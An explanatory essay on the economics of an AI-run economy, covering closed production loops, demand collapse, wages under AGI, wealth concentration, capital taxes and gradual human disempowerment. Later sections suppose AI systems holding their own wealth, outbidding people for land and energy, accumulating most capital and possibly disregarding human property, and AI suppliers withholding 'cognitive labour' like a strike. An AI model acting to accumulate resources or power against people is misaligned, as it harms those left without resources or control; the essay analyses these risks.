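Companies that replace their workers with AI risk running out of customers. This is the basis of a common objection to the idea of an AI-run economy, that people without wages can't buy anything. But an economy also has customers who don't earn wages.

### Three kinds of spending

Wage earners, owners and the government buy part of an economy's output, and companies buy the rest as new machines and buildings. This leaves out foreign trade and the materials that companies use up in making other things. If an economy produces 100 units a year, for example, wage earners might buy 55, owners and the government 25 (including yachts and hospitals), and companies the other 20.

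If automation halves what wage earners buy, from 55 to 27.5, the economy can still sell output worth 100 only if other buyers spend an extra 27.5 in total. If they spend less, companies have unsold goods and cut production. In the opposite extreme case, investment could replace all other spending, and the economy would grow without making anything for people.

### "Ascended Economy?"

Scott Alexander imagines that extreme in his 2016 post *Ascended Economy?* on Slate Star Codex. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The final buyer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

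The company then replaces the inventor with a design program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with an algorithm. Each change makes it more profitable. Next, an investment fund run by an algorithm becomes its owner, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials rather than into family cars. If the same thing happens everywhere, automated banks lend to automated companies that supply other automated companies. The economy builds mines, railways and robot factories, and its growth figures look healthy, but no person gets anything from it.

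In a closed production loop, producers sell only to one another and make nothing for people to consume. Alexander's smallest example has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots and sells them for money or cheap steel. The other uses mining robots to produce steel and sells it for money or cheap robots. The two could keep trading and expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

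Alexander doubts that companies would create such a loop on purpose. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other customers. Later companies could sell to those companies, and so on, but each chain still ended with a person. Nobody wants a loop for its own sake, so nobody has a reason to pay for one. He thinks, less confidently, that ownership should also lead back to people, since a person had to invest in the first company.

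A loop could still form by accident. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. He also worries about long supply chains in which each company serves the next slightly badly. If each of a hundred companies preserved 99% of its customer's purpose, only 37% would remain at the end.

He explains how companies start, but a company can change its customers later, as the battery maker does in his own story. Whether a loop could keep going after it stopped selling to people depends on how much its machines produce.

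### Steel, robots and no consumers

Suppose a robot produces 3 units of steel a year and then wears out, and a new robot takes 2 units to build. A hundred robots produce 300 units, enough for 150 new robots. The number of robots grows by half every year and reaches about 5,770 after ten years, even though no consumer buys anything.

The loop could instead supply people. Replacing the original 100 robots takes 200 units of steel a year, so the other 100 units could go into bicycles indefinitely. But if each robot mined only 2 units, the companies would trade 200 units of steel a year just to stay the same size, with none to spare. Sales between companies are therefore a poor sign of whether a loop can grow.

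The mathematician John von Neumann analysed economies of this kind in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, which he first presented in 1932. In his model, goods are made mainly from other goods, and the chains can be circular. The economy is in equilibrium when it meets four conditions:

- Production of every good is at least α times the amount used to make it, where α is the yearly growth factor.
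- Any good in surplus has a price of zero.
- No production process earns more than the interest factor β, so its output is worth at most β times its inputs.
- Companies don't use any process that earns less than β.

Von Neumann proved that, under his assumptions, an equilibrium exists in which α equals β. In the steel example, both are 1.5. If building a robot takes no time, a robot costs 2 units of steel. The mining company borrows the equivalent of 200 units to buy 100 robots, mines 300 units and uses them to repay the loan with 50% interest. The robot maker sells each robot for the value of its steel. Both companies break even, and neither could do better at those prices.

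*Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (Peskin, 2019) points out that the model does not distinguish between producers and consumers. A worker could appear in it only as another process, one that turns food and housing into labour. An economy that makes goods only to produce other goods can therefore be in equilibrium.

This doesn't show that markets would lead there. Von Neumann assumed that all surplus output goes back into production, and he considered only economies in which everything already grows at the same rate. Real surpluses have owners, who can consume them instead. A person who owned the 100 robots could take 100 units of steel a year starting now, or reinvest for ten years and then take about 5,770 a year. That is a good reason to wait ten years, but an owner who never consumes any of the steel gets no benefit from it.

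The loop would stay closed only if whoever controlled it wanted machines for their own sake or for power. Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggest that rival owners might build without limit to win an arms race or to remake the world to fit an ideology. Another commenter objects that these are very specific scenarios, not a normal extension of today's economy. The objection seems right, though military competition is common.

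### Layoffs that destroy demand

Spending could also fall if companies cut wages faster than other buyers increase their spending. The best-known version of this scenario is Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published in February 2026 as an imaginary memo from June 2028. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and other companies respond by using more AI to cut costs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that unemployment in the scenario reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index falls by 38%. Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

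*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives the best formal version of the argument. It explains why companies might keep automating even if they all saw the danger.

Suppose seven identical firms sell to the same customers. Each worker costs £100, and AI does the same job for £30. A laid-off worker recovers £30 through another job or benefits and so loses £70 of income. Workers spend half their income on the seven firms' products, so the firms together lose £35 of sales. But the firm that automated the job bears only a seventh of that loss, or £5, while it keeps the whole £70 saving.

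Automation also has a set-up cost, which rises from zero for the easiest job to £100 for the hardest. A firm acting alone automates every job with a set-up cost below £65. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would count the full £35 loss and automate only the jobs with a set-up cost below £35. The table uses the paper's illustrative numbers, scaled to a wage of £100.

| | Jobs automated | Workers' income per original job | Change in profit per original job |
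|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | £100.00 | £0.00 |
| Firms agree on a limit | 35% | £75.50 | +£6.10 |
| Each firm decides alone | 65% | £54.50 | +£1.60 |

Both workers and owners do worse when each firm decides alone. A single firm with no competitors would stop automating at 35%, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. If replacing a worker with AI saved less than it removed in sales, competing firms could end up with lower profits than before they automated.

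The model covers only one sector, and money lost to that sector may be spent in another, so it doesn't show that a whole economy would run out of customers. In its basic version, the firms sell as much as before, but at lower prices, so no factory stands idle. It also assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the problem remains when owners spend something, but how serious it is depends on how much. In the example, if owners spent half of each £70 saving on the firms' products, they would replace the missing £35.

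### How far wages would have to fall

Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, considers the whole economy, using the example of an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over fishing, so the workers move to the coconut groves. Machines then take over the groves too, and the workers earn nothing. The owners each want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 units a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

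In his numerical model, output depends on demand:

output = baseline spending / (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Suppose baseline spending, which is what people would buy whatever their current income, starts at 38. Workers receive 60% of income and spend 90p of each extra pound, while owners receive the rest and spend 20p. On average, people spend 62p of each extra pound and leave 38p unspent, so output is 38 / 0.38, or 100. AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5% and prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Average spending from each extra pound falls to 23.5p, so output falls to 40 / 0.765, or about 52.

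The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Workers' share of income | Output if baseline spending is 40 | Output if it is 60 | Output if it is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 105 | 158 | 211 |
| 40% | 77 | 115 | 154 |
| 20% | 61 | 91 | 121 |
| 5% | 52 | 78 | 105 |

Imas thinks output is unlikely to shrink, partly because wages would have to fall so far. But that depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. If baseline spending is 40, output drops below 100 once workers' share falls below 57%, but if it is 80, output stays above 100 even when their share is only 5%.

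His other reasons are more convincing. People keep finding new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and foreign travel, and governments would probably act before the economy shrank much. He still expects weak demand to make AI-driven growth slower than some have forecast.

In Imas's model, owners save so much that companies can't find a use for the money. This is almost the reverse of the danger in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, where owners spend their windfall and save nothing to replace the machines.

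### Prices, interest rates and public money

Citrini says its spiral has "no natural brake". Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, answers that prices are the brake, because when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. Lower prices help anyone who still has an income but do little for someone who has none, since even a fully automated factory has to pay for energy and materials and can't give its products away.

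According to Fortune (2026), Citrini's founder uses the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the statistics but doesn't reach ordinary people. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, replies that if measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. This is true by definition, but it rules out only rising output without buyers. It is also consistent with output and spending falling together, as they do in Imas's example.

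Citadel's more useful point is that Citrini's scenario needs several things to go wrong at once. AI would have to spread much faster and replace nearly all workers, computing would have to expand without limit, investment would have to absorb hardly any of the savings, and governments would have to do nothing. Computing alone would limit automation, since rapid automation would push up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. Capital Economics' *On that AI "doom loop"* also concludes that Citrini overstates the likely damage.

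Lower interest rates could help by making it cheaper to build machines. In a version of Imas's model with investment, the economy initially invests 15% of its output. After wages collapse, it would need to invest over 50% to keep output at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough for that, output drops to about 37.

Imas considers 50% unrealistic without many more profitable projects. But an economy building robots as fast as it could might have those projects, since rapid growth in an automated economy requires owners to reinvest much of its output. The same shift of income from workers to owners could therefore lead to a slump or an industrial explosion, depending on whether investors expect new machines to be profitable.

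So far, AI investment has added to demand. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, finds that AI-driven demand has been pushing up prices, including those of memory chips, for two years. This evidence comes from a period when companies are building data centres and most people still have jobs. It doesn't show what would happen if companies stopped building or those jobs disappeared.

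Governments could also make up the shortfall in spending directly. In Imas's first example, where baseline spending is 40, spending falls 36.5 short of the amount needed to keep output at 100. The table shows three ways to make up the difference.

| Source of spending | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Companies invest more | 36.5 |
| The government taxes owners and buys goods and services | 46 |
| The government taxes owners and gives the money to former workers | 52 |

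The taxes have to raise more than 36.5 because owners would have spent a fifth of the taxed money themselves, and former workers save a tenth of what they receive. These are very large sums for an economy of 100, but several European governments already spend over 40% of national income.

Transfers would let people keep buying but wouldn't stop firms from automating too much. In the seven-firm example, a universal basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates, so each firm still automates 65% of its jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation instead. A tax of £30 per automated job, equal to the sales the other six firms lose when one firm automates a job, would cut this to 35%.

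### An economy tied to what people buy

An economy can have enough spending and still not make what people want. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) examines an economy that has no human workers or managers and is meant to maximise the value of what people consume. The paper builds on the work of Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet economist who developed a method for planning production.

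Each process in the model turns some goods into others. Some goods reach consumers, whose purchases set their prices. Goods used only inside production, such as an engine on its way into a car, count for nothing towards the goal. But they still receive shadow prices, which reflect how much they help to make things that people buy. McAllester shows that production meets the model's test for an optimum exactly when these prices satisfy two conditions:

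- Every process in use breaks even.
- No unused process would make a profit.

A central planner with this goal and a market of competing AI companies can therefore end up making the same things.

In the steel example, suppose there is room for only 100 robots to mine, and a bicycle takes one unit of steel and sells for £100. Steel then has a shadow price of £100 and a robot £200. A mining company that uses a £200 robot and pays £100 for access to the ore gets 3 units of steel worth £300, so it breaks even. Each year, 200 units of steel are used to replace the robots, and the other 100 become bicycles.

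An extra robot would have nowhere to mine, and no consumer would want it. Nobody would use £200 of steel to build one, because it would be worth nothing. The robots have value only because people buy bicycles, so this economy avoids the closed loop that von Neumann's model allows.

The result depends on the economy having that goal. The model also describes a single moment, with no saving or growth, and its test for an optimum can miss better arrangements that are very different from the current one. McAllester asks whether an automated economy would keep its goal as it changed. For example, it might learn to raise the value of consumption by persuading people to want expensive things.

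Rich people also have more say than poor people over what gets produced, because they can spend more. Suppose ten people have £1 million each to spend and 990 people have £1,000 each. The ten have 91% of the spending power. If one of them offers £600 for a field to use as a golf course and a group of poor families can offer only £500 to grow food on it, the field becomes a golf course. Such an economy has plenty of demand but may still leave most people short of food. McAllester suggests that prices would reflect people's values better if everyone had the same basic income, but he leaves fairness out of his model. How much each person could buy would depend on who received the income from the machines.

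### AI systems as customers

AI systems might also become customers. In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff (2025) imagines technology companies selling energy, memory and processing power to AI agents, which pay with cryptocurrency they earn by working for other companies. Business owners would no longer need human customers. He thinks this could free people to run a separate economy for food and housing, though he accepts that the two economies would compete for energy. They would probably also compete for land, and an AI sector with more money could outbid people for both.

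An agent is a new source of demand if it has its own budget and chooses how to spend it. Buying computing to do a job for its owner doesn't add demand in this sense. If a shop pays an agent £100 and the agent spends £80 of it on computing, that £80 is one of the shop's costs, which the shop has to recover from its own customers.

Suppose an AI system with its own money offers £250 for every extra robot, perhaps because its goal is to have as many as possible. The 100 spare units of steel would earn £10,000 if made into bicycles but £12,500 if made into 50 robots. In an ordinary market, the steel would go into robots and people would get no bicycles. McAllester's economy would still make bicycles, but only because its goal counts no purchases except those by humans.

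In his Slate Star Codex post, Alexander considers a small version of this, in which a philanthropist sets up an automated charity that supports mathematical research and holds 0.1% of the money in the economy. He expects the economy to remain overwhelmingly geared towards people, because such an entity has only as much power as its share of the money gives it.

AI systems' share of wealth might not stay small. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a "dual" economy in which AI systems control their own earnings but respect human property, so people and AI both accumulate capital. The human share gradually shrinks towards zero, even though nobody takes anything from people. If an AI system started with 0.1% of all wealth and its wealth grew by 10% a year while everyone else's grew by 2%, it would own half of everything after about 91 years. At 6.5% a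 year, it would own only about 5% by then. If it spent enough of its income that its wealth grew no faster than everyone else's, its share would stay at 0.1%.

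## Who would receive the income

Most people of working age live mainly on wages. If AI did most of the work, they might still earn wages, live on returns from shares and other property, or receive transfers, which are payments from a government or charity.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. He assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives producing energy as an example. Other work, perhaps including literature and hospitality, is supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, because growth would otherwise stall for lack of people.

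If all work is bottleneck work, output then follows a simple rule:

output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

Here A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker's wage is A times the compute needed to replace her in whichever of her tasks is hardest for AI, because employing her saves that compute. If the compute needed to replace a surveyor for an hour rents for $30, employers would pay her no more than $30 an hour, and competition between them would push her pay up to about that. Supplementary work that stays with people pays less than it would cost to rent the compute to replace them, since companies would otherwise automate it.

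The surveyor's pay stays above zero because compute always has other uses, but it doesn't rise with the economy. If compute grew a thousandfold, she would still earn $30. A general improvement in AI would not change her pay. If every task needed half as much compute, each unit would produce twice as much and rent for twice as much. Her pay would fall, however, if AI improved more at surveying than at other work.

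Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero, possibly fast. When there is just enough compute to replace all workers, labour's share is at most 50%. If compute then doubled every ten months, that maximum would fall to 1% in about five and a half years.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy must pay them at least as much. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025) calls the gain to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, but workers might not gain from moving to full automation from today's partly automated economy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI might also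 gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.

Wages during the transition also depend on what holds automation back. In Restrepo's model, total wages rise smoothly if the limit is a shortage of compute. If the limit is knowing how to automate each task, a breakthrough can suddenly cut a group's pay. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, and think the change could be slow. They cite a study of computer-vision tasks that AI can already do, which found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

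### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Some economists reassure workers by pointing to comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 contracts or cook 50 meals in an hour, and a person can write one contract or cook five meals. The AI system gives up two contracts for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of a contract. If they trade one meal for one contract, the person can get five contracts for an hour of cooking instead of one for an hour of writing, and the AI system gives up one contract per meal instead of two.

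Comparative advantage doesn't determine how much a person earns. Suppose an AI system can cook 50 meals an hour, costs $2 an hour to run, and competition pushes prices down to that cost. A meal then sells for 4 cents, so a person who cooks five meals an hour earns 20 cents an hour, or $1.60 in an eight-hour day. Cooking is still her better option, because writing contracts would earn her only 2 cents an hour. But she can't live on $1.60 a day if her food and rent cost $10 a day.

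Her living costs would fall as well, because machines would make many goods cheaply. But machines can't easily make more of some things, especially land. Workers with their own farms could ignore AI and live as before, while those without land would have to rent it, perhaps against competition from companies that wanted it for data centres or solar panels. Restrepo accepts that his argument about total wages fails if people and AI compete for scarce resources. He replies that wages and rents together would still rise, and that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. But a tenant who owns nothing would get no share of the rents.

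The economic historian Gregory Clark made a similar point about England's working horses. After engines arrived, there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people any essential job, either. Ricardo's theory requires only one of the two trading partners to specialise. In Restrepo's model, the AI sector is so large that it does every kind of bottleneck work itself, and its costs determine human wages.

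### Fewer jobs, perhaps with better pay

Edhan and Hellman find that total wages can either vanish or survive as automation nears completion. In their model, total wages are then roughly proportional to:

(1 − β) × a^θ × h

As before, β is the share of tasks that machines do, and a^θ is the boost that AI gives people in the remaining tasks. The last term, h, is the effect of other inputs, including physical capital. Suppose the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 10% a year, better tools add 6% a year to what people earn from those tasks, and growth in other inputs adds 2% a year. Total wages then fall by nearly 3% a year towards zero. If better tools add 10% a year instead, total wages grow by about 1% a year.

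Jobs disappear more slowly than tasks at first, because a job needs a person until machines can do all of its core tasks. The table uses Edhan and Hellman's formula, which assumes that tasks are automated independently of one another.

| Tasks automated | Jobs still needing a person, 5 core tasks each | Jobs still needing a person, 20 core tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 67% | 99% |
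| 90% | 41% | 88% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% |

Employment could look healthy until late in automation and then drop quickly. Near full automation, halving the tasks left to people roughly halves both total wages and the number of jobs, so average income per job stays the same. If AI makes the remaining workers more productive, average income per job can even rise while total wages fall toward zero.

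That average does not help people without a job. If total wages shrink towards zero while the number of people who want work stays the same, income from work per person also shrinks towards zero, however well the remaining jobs pay.

### Work that customers want people to do

Customers may pay extra for a human. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports that the technology analyst Ben Thompson expects people to keep preferring human-made content and human connection even if AI can do every job. Restrepo answers that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch. He suggests that few parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child. This is persuasive for medicine but less so for sport, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for, as Thompson and colleagues point out. No amount of compute can replace that, so Restrepo's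 ceiling on wages would not apply to athletes.

If people had enough machine-made goods, they could even spend most of their money on human work. Forethought gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is machine-made goods and L is human services. If L is fixed at 1 and prices reflect what an extra unit is worth to the buyer, services make up 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. The share rises because an extra unit of machine-made goods becomes worth almost nothing.

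Forethought still thinks labour's share of income will probably approach zero eventually. It adds that a few top entertainers could keep the share up, but even then typical wages would shrink relative to the economy.

### Why wealth might keep concentrating

If wages shrink relative to the economy, income depends more on what people own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when additional capital, such as hammers, raised workers' wages and so limited inequality. This effect largely disappears once capital and labour become gross substitutes, meaning that capital can readily replace workers.

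The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures:

| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest recorded income inequality (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of public company shares | Probably well over 0.9 |

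If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, income would be as unequal as wealth is now, at about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect more inequality than that, because about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which ordinarily don't help build robots. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they suggest income inequality might settle at around 0.95.

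Differences in saving and returns would increase inequality further. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 12% a year and reinvests 80% of the income. Another has $100,000, earns 8% and reinvests 20%. After 30 years, the first has about $156 million and the second about $161,000, so a hundredfold gap has grown to nearly a thousandfold. Today the second family could catch up a little through rising wages, or a child could found a successful company. Trammell and Patel expect that people will no longer be able to catch up by founding companies when AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs.

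Small investors may also miss the best investments. Usually only founders, early employees and large investors can buy into private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Trammell and Patel concede that AI could reverse this trend by making such companies easier to value or by pooling small savings.

### Why poorer countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries have plenty of workers who lack good equipment, so importing machines and know-how raises their output quickly. If robots can do the work anywhere, a large workforce no longer attracts investment.

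Suppose one country owns $200,000 of capital per person and another owns $20,000. If both earn the same return and save at the same rate, the first stays ten times as rich indefinitely. Trammell and Patel think natural resources could help some countries, as oil helps the Gulf states attract data centres. But resource owners receive only about 5% of world income, and many of those owners are foreign. In South Africa, foreigners own about half the natural resources.

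### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel argue that only a highly progressive worldwide tax on capital could keep wealth and pre-tax income from becoming extremely unequal. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, because people seem to care less about what they leave than about what they spend. About half of inherited wealth is money people would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned for.

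The tax has to be global because automation makes capital easier to move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, so she puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, she would have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade, but at a 100% return this would take a year or less. Robot factories would not need to stay near skilled workers, and a tax haven that attracted enough factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

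A growing economy could afford generous transfers if its government could collect the tax to fund them. If income is $90,000 per person and 90% of it goes to capital, a 25% tax on capital income would fund a payment of about $20,000 to each person. If the economy grows tenfold, a 2.5% tax would fund the same payment. Restrepo suggests that the public could instead own compute and share the returns, as some places do with oil.

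In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the tax. He accepts that capital's share may rise, perhaps to 70% or 80%. But he argues that labour's share can reach zero only if people have no useful role at all or capital keeps growing without limit relative to labour. For capital to keep growing like that, new machines must always earn enough to cover their loss of value and reward savers for waiting. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, it must earn more than 33% a year, however much of it there is.

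That hurdle is lower than it looks, because much of the 30% comes from newer chips that do more work for each dollar, and the same progress lets owners buy more capacity with the money they reinvest. If progress stopped, chips would lose value more slowly. Inequality could also become severe even if labour's share never reached zero. If the richest 1% owned half of all capital and capital's share of national income rose from 30% to 80%, their capital income would rise from 15% to 40% of national income.

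Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means that machines must earn 10% before tax. People therefore build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines earn lower wages. A worldwide tax stops investors from moving their money abroad, but they can still spend it instead of saving it. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth but consider it worthwhile.

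The objection applies best to the decades before full automation, which are Albrecht's main concern. After full automation, an extra robot earns about the same however many already exist, so building fewer doesn't raise the return on the rest. The tax then cuts what owners keep and slows growth, but hardly any wages are left for it to reduce.

In a later addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel describe a flat consumption tax that would fund equal payments to everyone. Under the simplest growth rule, the tax would not discourage saving. But ownership of capital could still become more concentrated, so they don't think the payments would be enough to keep power widely shared.

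### If AI systems hold some of the wealth

These arguments assume that people own the capital. Zvi's *Dos Capital* lists two other premises that Trammell and Patel leave implicit: that everyone respects property claims of any size forever, and that a working human government can collect taxes. In a comment below Trammell and Patel's essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI systems will end up owning nearly everything, because fast change creates new kinds of capital and AI systems would know better than people which to buy. People couldn't buy a small piece of everything instead, because no index fund would cover it all.

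Whether the law would allow AI systems to own property is a separate matter, but the arithmetic of their share is simple. Suppose they start with 1% of all wealth. If their wealth and people's wealth each grow at a constant, continuously compounded rate, the time until the two are equal is:

years to parity = ln(99) / (growth rate of AI wealth − growth rate of human wealth)

| AI systems' share of wealth | AI wealth grows 10% a year, human wealth 7% | AI wealth grows 30% a year, human wealth 10% |
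|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 years | 12 years |
| 50% | 153 years | 23 years |
| 90% | 226 years | 34 years |
| 99% | 306 years | 46 years |

The slower case could happen even if AI systems invest no better than people. If everyone earns 10% a year, but people spend 3% of their wealth each year and AI systems spend nothing, AI-held wealth grows three percentage points faster. An annual tax of 3% on AI-held wealth would close that gap. The faster case would probably require AI systems to invest much better than people as well as spend less.

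People would become richer in both cases while their share shrank. By the time of parity, human wealth would have grown about 45,000-fold in the slower case and tenfold in the faster one.

### Living as a small shareholder

The economist Robin Hanson is optimistic that people could live on income from what they own. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he imagines an economy run by software copies of human brains, in which competition makes human labour nearly worthless. But people start out owning almost all the capital, so those who keep a share of it can live comfortably, much as retired people do now. This depends on stable property rights, and Hanson recognises that people with no property, insurance or help from others could starve.

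People's total income could grow even if their share of the economy's income shrank. If the economy grew 10,000-fold while people's share of income fell from 100% to 0.1%, their total income would be ten times as large as before. They could buy far more of anything that machines made cheaply.

The kind of property people own may matter as much as its value, because land rents could rise faster than many people's incomes. If total income grew about 10,000-fold and landowners still received 5% of it, rents would also rise about 10,000-fold. People with ten times their old income could then rent only a thousandth as much land as before. Someone who owned a house and garden could stay as long as the authorities respected the title, but a tenant with a few shares might have to leave.

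Hanson's comparison with retired people also suggests why human owners might keep their property. Workers today could take what retired people own, but they rarely try, partly because the same laws protect their own savings. AI systems that relied on property law to trade with one another would have a similar reason to leave people's property alone. If people held 0.1% of the wealth, taking all of it would make the AI systems only about 0.1% richer, which might not be worth the disruption.

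But pensioners can vote, and most workers expect to grow old. AI systems would have no similar reason to care how the law treated people. Governments have often seized the property of a minority while leaving other owners secure, and people with a tiny share of the wealth could become such a minority.

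## What would make an AI-run economy hard to reverse

Whether people could change course in an AI-run economy depends on more than how much of it they own. The argument that they would be stuck has four steps:

1. Production comes to depend on AI.
2. Switching AI off becomes very costly.
3. Governments come to rely more on revenue from AI than on workers.
4. People who want to change course lose the political power to do it.

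Each step makes the next more likely but not certain. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be 41%, so critics can accept most of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

### How production comes to depend on AI

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the influence people have on the economy now. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and workers' pay is about 60%. People sometimes use this influence deliberately, by striking or boycotting a company, but mostly they use it without trying. A café makes coffee its customers like because they can pay for it, and they can pay because other companies need their work. If AI does that work instead, companies need people less, and people have less to spend.

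Competition pushes companies to hand over work and decisions to AI, as in the Production Web. Kulveit and colleagues add that a company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the compute, while a human expert takes years to train. They also note that employers must pay payroll taxes and obey minimum-wage and safety laws that don't apply to software.

People may stop learning a job before AI can do it. Suppose students expect AI to take over accounting within five years. Few of them train as accountants, and firms stop hiring trainees. Even if AI turns out worse than expected, firms have to use it because they can't find enough accountants.

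Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, fears a wider collapse in human skills as part of a worst case, which he describes without a mathematical model. His example is AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind program that performed about as well as the median participant in programming contests. Its successor beat 85% of participants in 2023. A student who reads this has less reason to learn to program, so the same software might beat 95% of the next generation without improving. People also learn from classmates and colleagues, so a loss of skill could spread.

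AI can improve people's skills as well. Carvalho notes that Go players have learned new strategies from AI, and that in 2023 one of them beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. He also cites evidence that AI makes programmers and customer-support staff more productive.

*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that gradual disempowerment assumes uninterrupted technological progress, and that criticism applies to this step. If AI stopped improving when it could do half of all tasks, companies would still need people for the other half, and those people could still strike, earn and spend. The criticism applies less to the accounting example, because the students act on what they expect AI to do. But a mistake like theirs would probably correct itself in time, since a shortage of accountants would raise accountants' pay.

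### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment is one of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish. People stay comfortable, perhaps living on dividends or government payments while GDP grows quickly, but they lose their influence over the economy. AI systems make more of the decisions and control more of the resources, until almost all economic activity serves the systems' own operations.

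In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI systems may outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Companies may also stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. For example, a fertiliser plant might switch to making chemicals for chip factories if they paid more. Entertainment could still be almost free, because it needs little besides computing.

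The first outcome could gradually turn into the second if food and rent rose faster than people's incomes. Until then, people who are getting richer have little reason to give up cheap goods, and each year they wait may make it harder to change course.

### The cost of switching AI off

Suppose a country uses AI to plan its food deliveries, a job that used to take 20,000 people. In the first year of AI planning, most of those people could return to the job within weeks. Ten years later they have retired or forgotten how to do it, and the country can train only 5,000 new planners a year. If it then switches the AI system off all at once, it is short of 20,000 planners in the first year after the switch-off, 15,000 in the second, 10,000 in the third and 5,000 in the fourth. If each missing planner means £500,000 of undelivered food a year, the total loss is £25 billion.

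The country could instead keep the AI system running while it trained people to replace it. All the food would still arrive, and the main cost would be the trainees' pay. Reversal may therefore be affordable if people see the need years ahead, but very expensive if they suddenly discover the system is unsafe.

A government could seize the data centres, which are large buildings that can't be moved abroad. But it would then have to keep the planning system running, so the country would depend on AI as much as before. Seizure also wouldn't help if the system ran on computers in another country. Carvalho imagines American AI companies using their control of other countries' "cognitive labour" to call the equivalent of a national strike there.

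A government could also reverse course gradually by stopping the country from buying new chips, because chips lose their value within several years. If they last five years, the country would lose about a fifth of its original computing capacity each year. In the food example, this would leave just enough time to train the planners. The policy would fail if companies could rent computing abroad, and exporters would oppose it because foreign competitors would have newer chips.

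AI models become outdated even faster than chips. This threatens the company that made a model, but it does little to reverse automation, since customers usually replace an old model with a new one rather than with people.

Competition between AI companies also limits their power. In Carvalho's worst case, a few companies have a lasting lead and can charge their customers high prices. Suppose an insurer has dismissed its claims staff and saves £10 million a year by using AI. If only one company can supply a good enough system, it can raise its price until it takes nearly all of the £10 million, but if ten companies can, the insurer keeps most of the saving.

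Carvalho wrote just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely available model that suggested advanced AI could be cheap. If small organisations could run such AI on their own computers, no supplier could threaten to cut them off. He still expects some danger, because large companies could dominate the applications built on cheap models. Cheap AI could reduce dependence on any one AI company, but it would also let more employers dismiss their staff, which could increase dependence on AI overall.

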